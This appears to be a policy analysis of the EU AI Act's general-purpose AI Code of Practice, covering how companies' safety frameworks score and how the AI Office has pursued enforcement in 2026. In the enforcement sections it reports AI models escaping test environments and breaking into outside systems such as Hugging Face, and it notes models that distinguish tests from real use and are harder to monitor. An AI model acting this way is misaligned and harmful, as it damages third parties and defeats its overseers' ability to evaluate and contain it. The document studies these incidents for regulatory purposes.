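Anthropic has kept revising the policy. According to its version history, an April update clarified that the company could still pause if it thought this appropriate, and another let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects board members, request outside review of Risk Reports. A May update revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists a version dated 8 July, the fifth in under five months.

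The Code did not stop Anthropic from withdrawing its most demanding promise, because that promise was in a voluntary document. Keeping that document separate from its framework under the Code may have made the promise easier to withdraw. But Anthropic must still follow the chapter's rule that a signatory may go ahead with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. On paper, this rule is now stricter than the company's own policy, which allows it to report that risk across the industry is unacceptably high and release a model anyway. Anthropic could try to reconcile the rule with its policy by arguing that its model adds little to a danger that other developers have already created. It is unclear whether the AI Office would accept that argument.

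Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's Risk Reports contain broadly the same information that the Code asks companies to report to regulators. Anthropic publishes this information under a policy it can rewrite at will, and the Code guarantees the full account only to the AI Office, not to the public.

### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. Scores on each criterion could range from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. One researcher first scored three of the groups and another scored governance, then two more checked every score for consistency.

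The table sets their results beside each company's position on the Code.

| Company | Position on the Code | Overall | Identifying | Analysing | Treating | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | Signed | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | Not signed | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | Refused | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
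| Google DeepMind | Signed (as Google) | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | Signed | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | Signed | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Nvidia | Not signed | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | Not signed | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | Not signed | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | Signed | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |

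The median score is 18% for the seven companies that signed at least the safety chapter and 16% for the other five, so signing is a very poor indicator of the quality of a company's published framework. A company that matched the group's best practice on every criterion would score 54%. This helps explain how the chapter can resemble existing industry practice and still require a lot of a typical signatory.

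No company scored as much as 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, a decision the chapter also leaves to companies. Most scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has broken a promise.

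Low scores do not show that a company is violating the Code. The benchmark is deliberately more ambitious than current practice, and the researchers did not design its criteria to test compliance, although some resemble the Code's measures. They scored Anthropic's older voluntary policy instead of its compliance framework because they considered the policy more comprehensive, and they finished before the February rewrite. All of them worked at SaferAI, which helped G42 write the framework that came third.

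A score based on documents can also understate or overstate what a company does in practice. A company may take precautions that it does not publish, or publish promises that it does not keep. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. A company also earns credit for having a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model.

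xAI also loosened its framework soon after signing the chapter. Stelling and colleagues report that an earlier draft contained specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyber capabilities, and that the final version of August 2025 left the thresholds out. The final version was not without limits, however. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still counts xAI among nine companies with capability thresholds and notes its heavy use of numerical benchmarks.

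Broader ratings do not separate signatories from the rest either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies in six areas, ranked Anthropic first and Mistral last. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Of the three companies with failing grades, Mistral and xAI had signed the chapter and DeepSeek had not. Mistral may have given the AI Office an unpublished Framework, so its grade does not prove that it broke the Code.

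The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) finds that most risk management remained voluntary, even as a few jurisdictions began to turn some practices into law. It counts twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025, but this count does not measure compliance. The report also finds that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. A company could therefore follow its framework exactly and still put a model in too low a risk tier.

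## What enforcement has shown since August 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until a year later. By early December 2026 it had sent several rounds of questions to AI companies and was reportedly close to opening formal proceedings against two of them. It had not announced any fine or ordered any company to change or withdraw a model.

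### From questions to fines

The Commission enforces these rules through the AI Office. Four articles of the Act set out its main powers.

| Power | Article | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information | 91 | When it needs them to assess whether a company complies |
| Evaluate a model, with access to its source code if necessary | 92 | When the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks |
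| Request measures, including safeguards, restrictions on sale, withdrawal or recall | 93 | When necessary and appropriate; for safeguards against a systemic risk, only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern |
| Impose a fine | 101 | When a company intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, fails to answer a request or answers it misleadingly, refuses access to a model, or ignores a requested measure |

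The Commission can skip some of these steps. For example, it could fine a company for breaking the Act without first requesting any measures. But it cannot demand safeguards against a systemic risk until the AI Office or independent experts it appoints have evaluated the model.

Article 93 also gives the Commission the Act's most direct way to turn a company's promise into a legal duty. If a company in talks with the AI Office offers to take measures against a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding by decision and close the matter. If a company offered to follow part of its own Framework, the Commission could make that part binding. The Commission has not announced any such decision.

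The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account the commitments a company has made under a code of practice. The Act does not specify whether those commitments should raise or lower the fine. The natural reading is that a company that kept its commitments should pay less. A broken commitment could count against a company, because it is hard to claim not to have known about a risk after promising in writing to manage it.

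### The August requests

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the requests that week in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain:

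- how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright. According to Euractiv, if a company does not reply, the Commission can send a further request, and after that the company risks a fine.

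Reuters later gave a different account in an interview with Virkkunen, which Dunya News republished as *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*. Reuters reported that more than 30 companies had received safety questions and that copyright questions came afterwards. The earlier account is more likely to be right, because in it Virkkunen said the safety questions did not go to every provider, which fits Mätzler's description of additional questions for some. The Reuters article also puts the maximum fine at 7% of turnover, which is the Act's limit for prohibited uses of AI.

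The Commission has not named the recipients, although Virkkunen confirmed to Reuters that they included Chinese companies. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said in an interview that the news service MLex had identified OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as recipients (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). If MLex is right, Meta was questioned even though it had refused to sign the Code.

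The Commission's questions cover topics close to those in the Code's safety chapter. Article 55 requires cybersecurity but does not mention outside evaluators. Other parts of the Act refer to outside testing as an option. Recital 114 mentions "independent external testing" where appropriate, and Annex XI requires companies to describe any external adversarial testing where applicable. The Code goes further by making outside evaluation the default. The Commission may have asked about outside evaluators because it is using the Code as a guide to what the Act requires. It may also just be collecting information, because Article 91 lets it ask about anything it needs to judge compliance. A question about evaluators therefore does not prove that a company has a legal duty to hire them.

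### Which incidents companies must report

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

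OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act, but did not file a formal report about an incident in May in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) and said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

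It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report either incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) questions whether the Act required OpenAI to report even that breach. The Act's definition of a serious incident lists death and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It has no separate category for hacking, but the Code's Safety and Security chapter has one and gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

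The chapter therefore covers incidents that companies may not have to report under the Act. Missing the chapter's deadline does not in itself break the law, so the Commission would still have to show that the RubyGems incident was serious under the Act's definition.

OpenAI has another possible defence because both incidents happened before 2 August 2026, during the grace period that the Commission had promised signatories for implementing the Code. The promise did not suspend the Act, which already required companies to report serious incidents and assess systemic risks. But because of the promise, the Commission would find it awkward to build a case on a breach of the Code alone.

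### From questions to a possible investigation

Virkkunen gave two speeches in October that were probably about the August requests, since they covered the same topics. These requests are easy to confuse with the later ones about the incidents, partly because the press was reporting the later ones when Virkkunen spoke. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes both speeches. On 9 October, Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen again listed security, external evaluation and monitoring, and named no companies.

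The same day, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the escapes. According to a summary of the story in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient and had sent formal requests. Bloomberg's sources also said that requests about the breaches were sent in October.

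The Commission asked more questions in November. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, citing an article by Maximilian Henning). The scientific panel had contributed questions after its October meeting, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

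On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies received from both OpenAI and Anthropic" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

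Opening an investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's response. The company can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the EU, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

### Does the Act cover testing and internal use?

The companies' best defence may be that the Act did not apply. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before it reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it escaped during development. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product reaches the market. Experts have not agreed on how it applies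 to models still in testing.

Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. An accidental escape in which an agent breaks into a real company does not fit that definition well.

The Commission's statements are not fully consistent. It told Soares that providers must manage systemic risks from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. But an unnamed official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." In the official's view, the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it has little basis in Article 2(8), which depends on whether the model was on the market and does not mention where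 the damage occurred.

Bloomberg's sources suggested a more promising argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could use the escape as evidence that a company had failed to assess and mitigate the risks of a model the Act already covered, without treating the escape itself as a release. Article 55's reference to risks from a model's development supports this argument.

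The argument works best if the model that escaped was already on sale in the EU or later went on sale there. It is much weaker if the company never released the model. This matters in OpenAI's case because, according to its technical report on the Hugging Face breach, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes this finding and argues that the Act may still cover models that companies never release.

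Recital 97 of the Act gives that view some support. It exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". A model that helps to build a company's next product could arguably be essential to that product. But recitals are not binding, and a court would have to weigh this one against the plain exclusion in Article 2(8).

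The chapter is clearer than the Act. Measure 4.2 lets a signatory go ahead only if the risks are acceptable, and it covers a model's development and use as well as its release. "Development" naturally includes testing before release, and "use" is broad enough to include a company's own use. As signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic therefore promised to consider the risks of both.

That promise cannot extend the Act, however, because the chapter applies to models with systemic risk as the Act defines them. Measure 4.2 helps show what an adequate risk assessment should have included for a model that the Act covers, but it gives the Commission nothing to enforce when a model falls outside the Act.

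Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators examine whether companies are keeping their commitments under the Code. He also wants regulators to clarify which safeguards they could require, such as cutting a model's internet access until the company fixes a safety problem. The AI Office could do much of this by asking signatories what they changed in the risk assessments of the models they already sell, without having to settle the dispute about Article 2(8).

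### Can the AI Office check what companies tell it?

In November 2026, three civil society groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) sent an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the leaders of the member states. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, the signers object that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

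The Act partly addresses this objection. Companies risk a fine for misleading answers, and the AI Office can get information without relying on the developer's account of itself. It can test a model directly, and according to Mätzler, it has set up a tool for whistleblowers and a channel for reports from companies that build on others' models.

Even so, the public record so far contains only questions and answers. The AI Office has not announced an evaluation under Article 92, and the most important facts about the summer's incidents came from the companies involved. Members of the scientific panel told Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews story. On present evidence, the letter describes a real weakness in how the Commission is using the Act more than a gap in the Commission's powers.

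Checking companies' claims takes skilled people. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office already has the necessary powers but needs political backing, resources and technical expertise. Uuk told Jahangir that Axel Voss, another member of the Parliament, has also criticised the level of enforcement.

The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of a scientific panel of 60 experts. The Commission also has a lead scientific adviser who supports model testing. The panel can advise the AI Office's staff and alert the office to systemic risks, but it can't replace a large permanent team of testers. Most of its members work in academia, and in late November it was still deciding on the scope of its first work on evaluations, cyber risks and loss of control.

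### American pressure and the size of the fines

Many of the companies under scrutiny are American, and the US government opposes international regulation of AI. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Virkkunen has acknowledged this opposition and promised to keep enforcing the EU's rules. After the US midterm elections in November, the Financial Times reported that EU officials hoped a weakened President Trump would make a global agreement easier.

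This is evidence of a dispute about international rules, but it does not show that American pressure has delayed or softened any case under the AI Act. The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic despite that opposition. Fining a company or ordering a model off the market would be a much harder test of its independence.

Benifei also calls for fines large enough to deter. The maximum of 3% of turnover allows large fines against the largest companies. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so its maximum would be about $12 billion if the Commission counted the whole group's turnover. OpenAI and Anthropic are smaller, but each now has sales running at tens of billions of dollars a year, so the maximum for each would be between several hundred million dollars and a few billion.

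Rapid growth weakens the deterrent, because the maximum fine depends on turnover in the preceding financial year. Suppose a company's turnover rises from €10 billion one year to €40 billion the next. A fine imposed in the second year could not exceed €300 million, or 0.75% of that year's turnover. The company might accept such a fine rather than delay an important model by several months.

Such a company could lose far more from being shut out of the EU market than from the fine. Pandit considers restrictions on sale one of the strongest tools in the Act, but warned Soares that a company could claim to have fixed the problem or replaced the model. The AI Office would then need to test that claim. A restriction would also put little pressure on a company over a model it uses only in-house, unless the Commission could tie the case to products the company sells in Europe.
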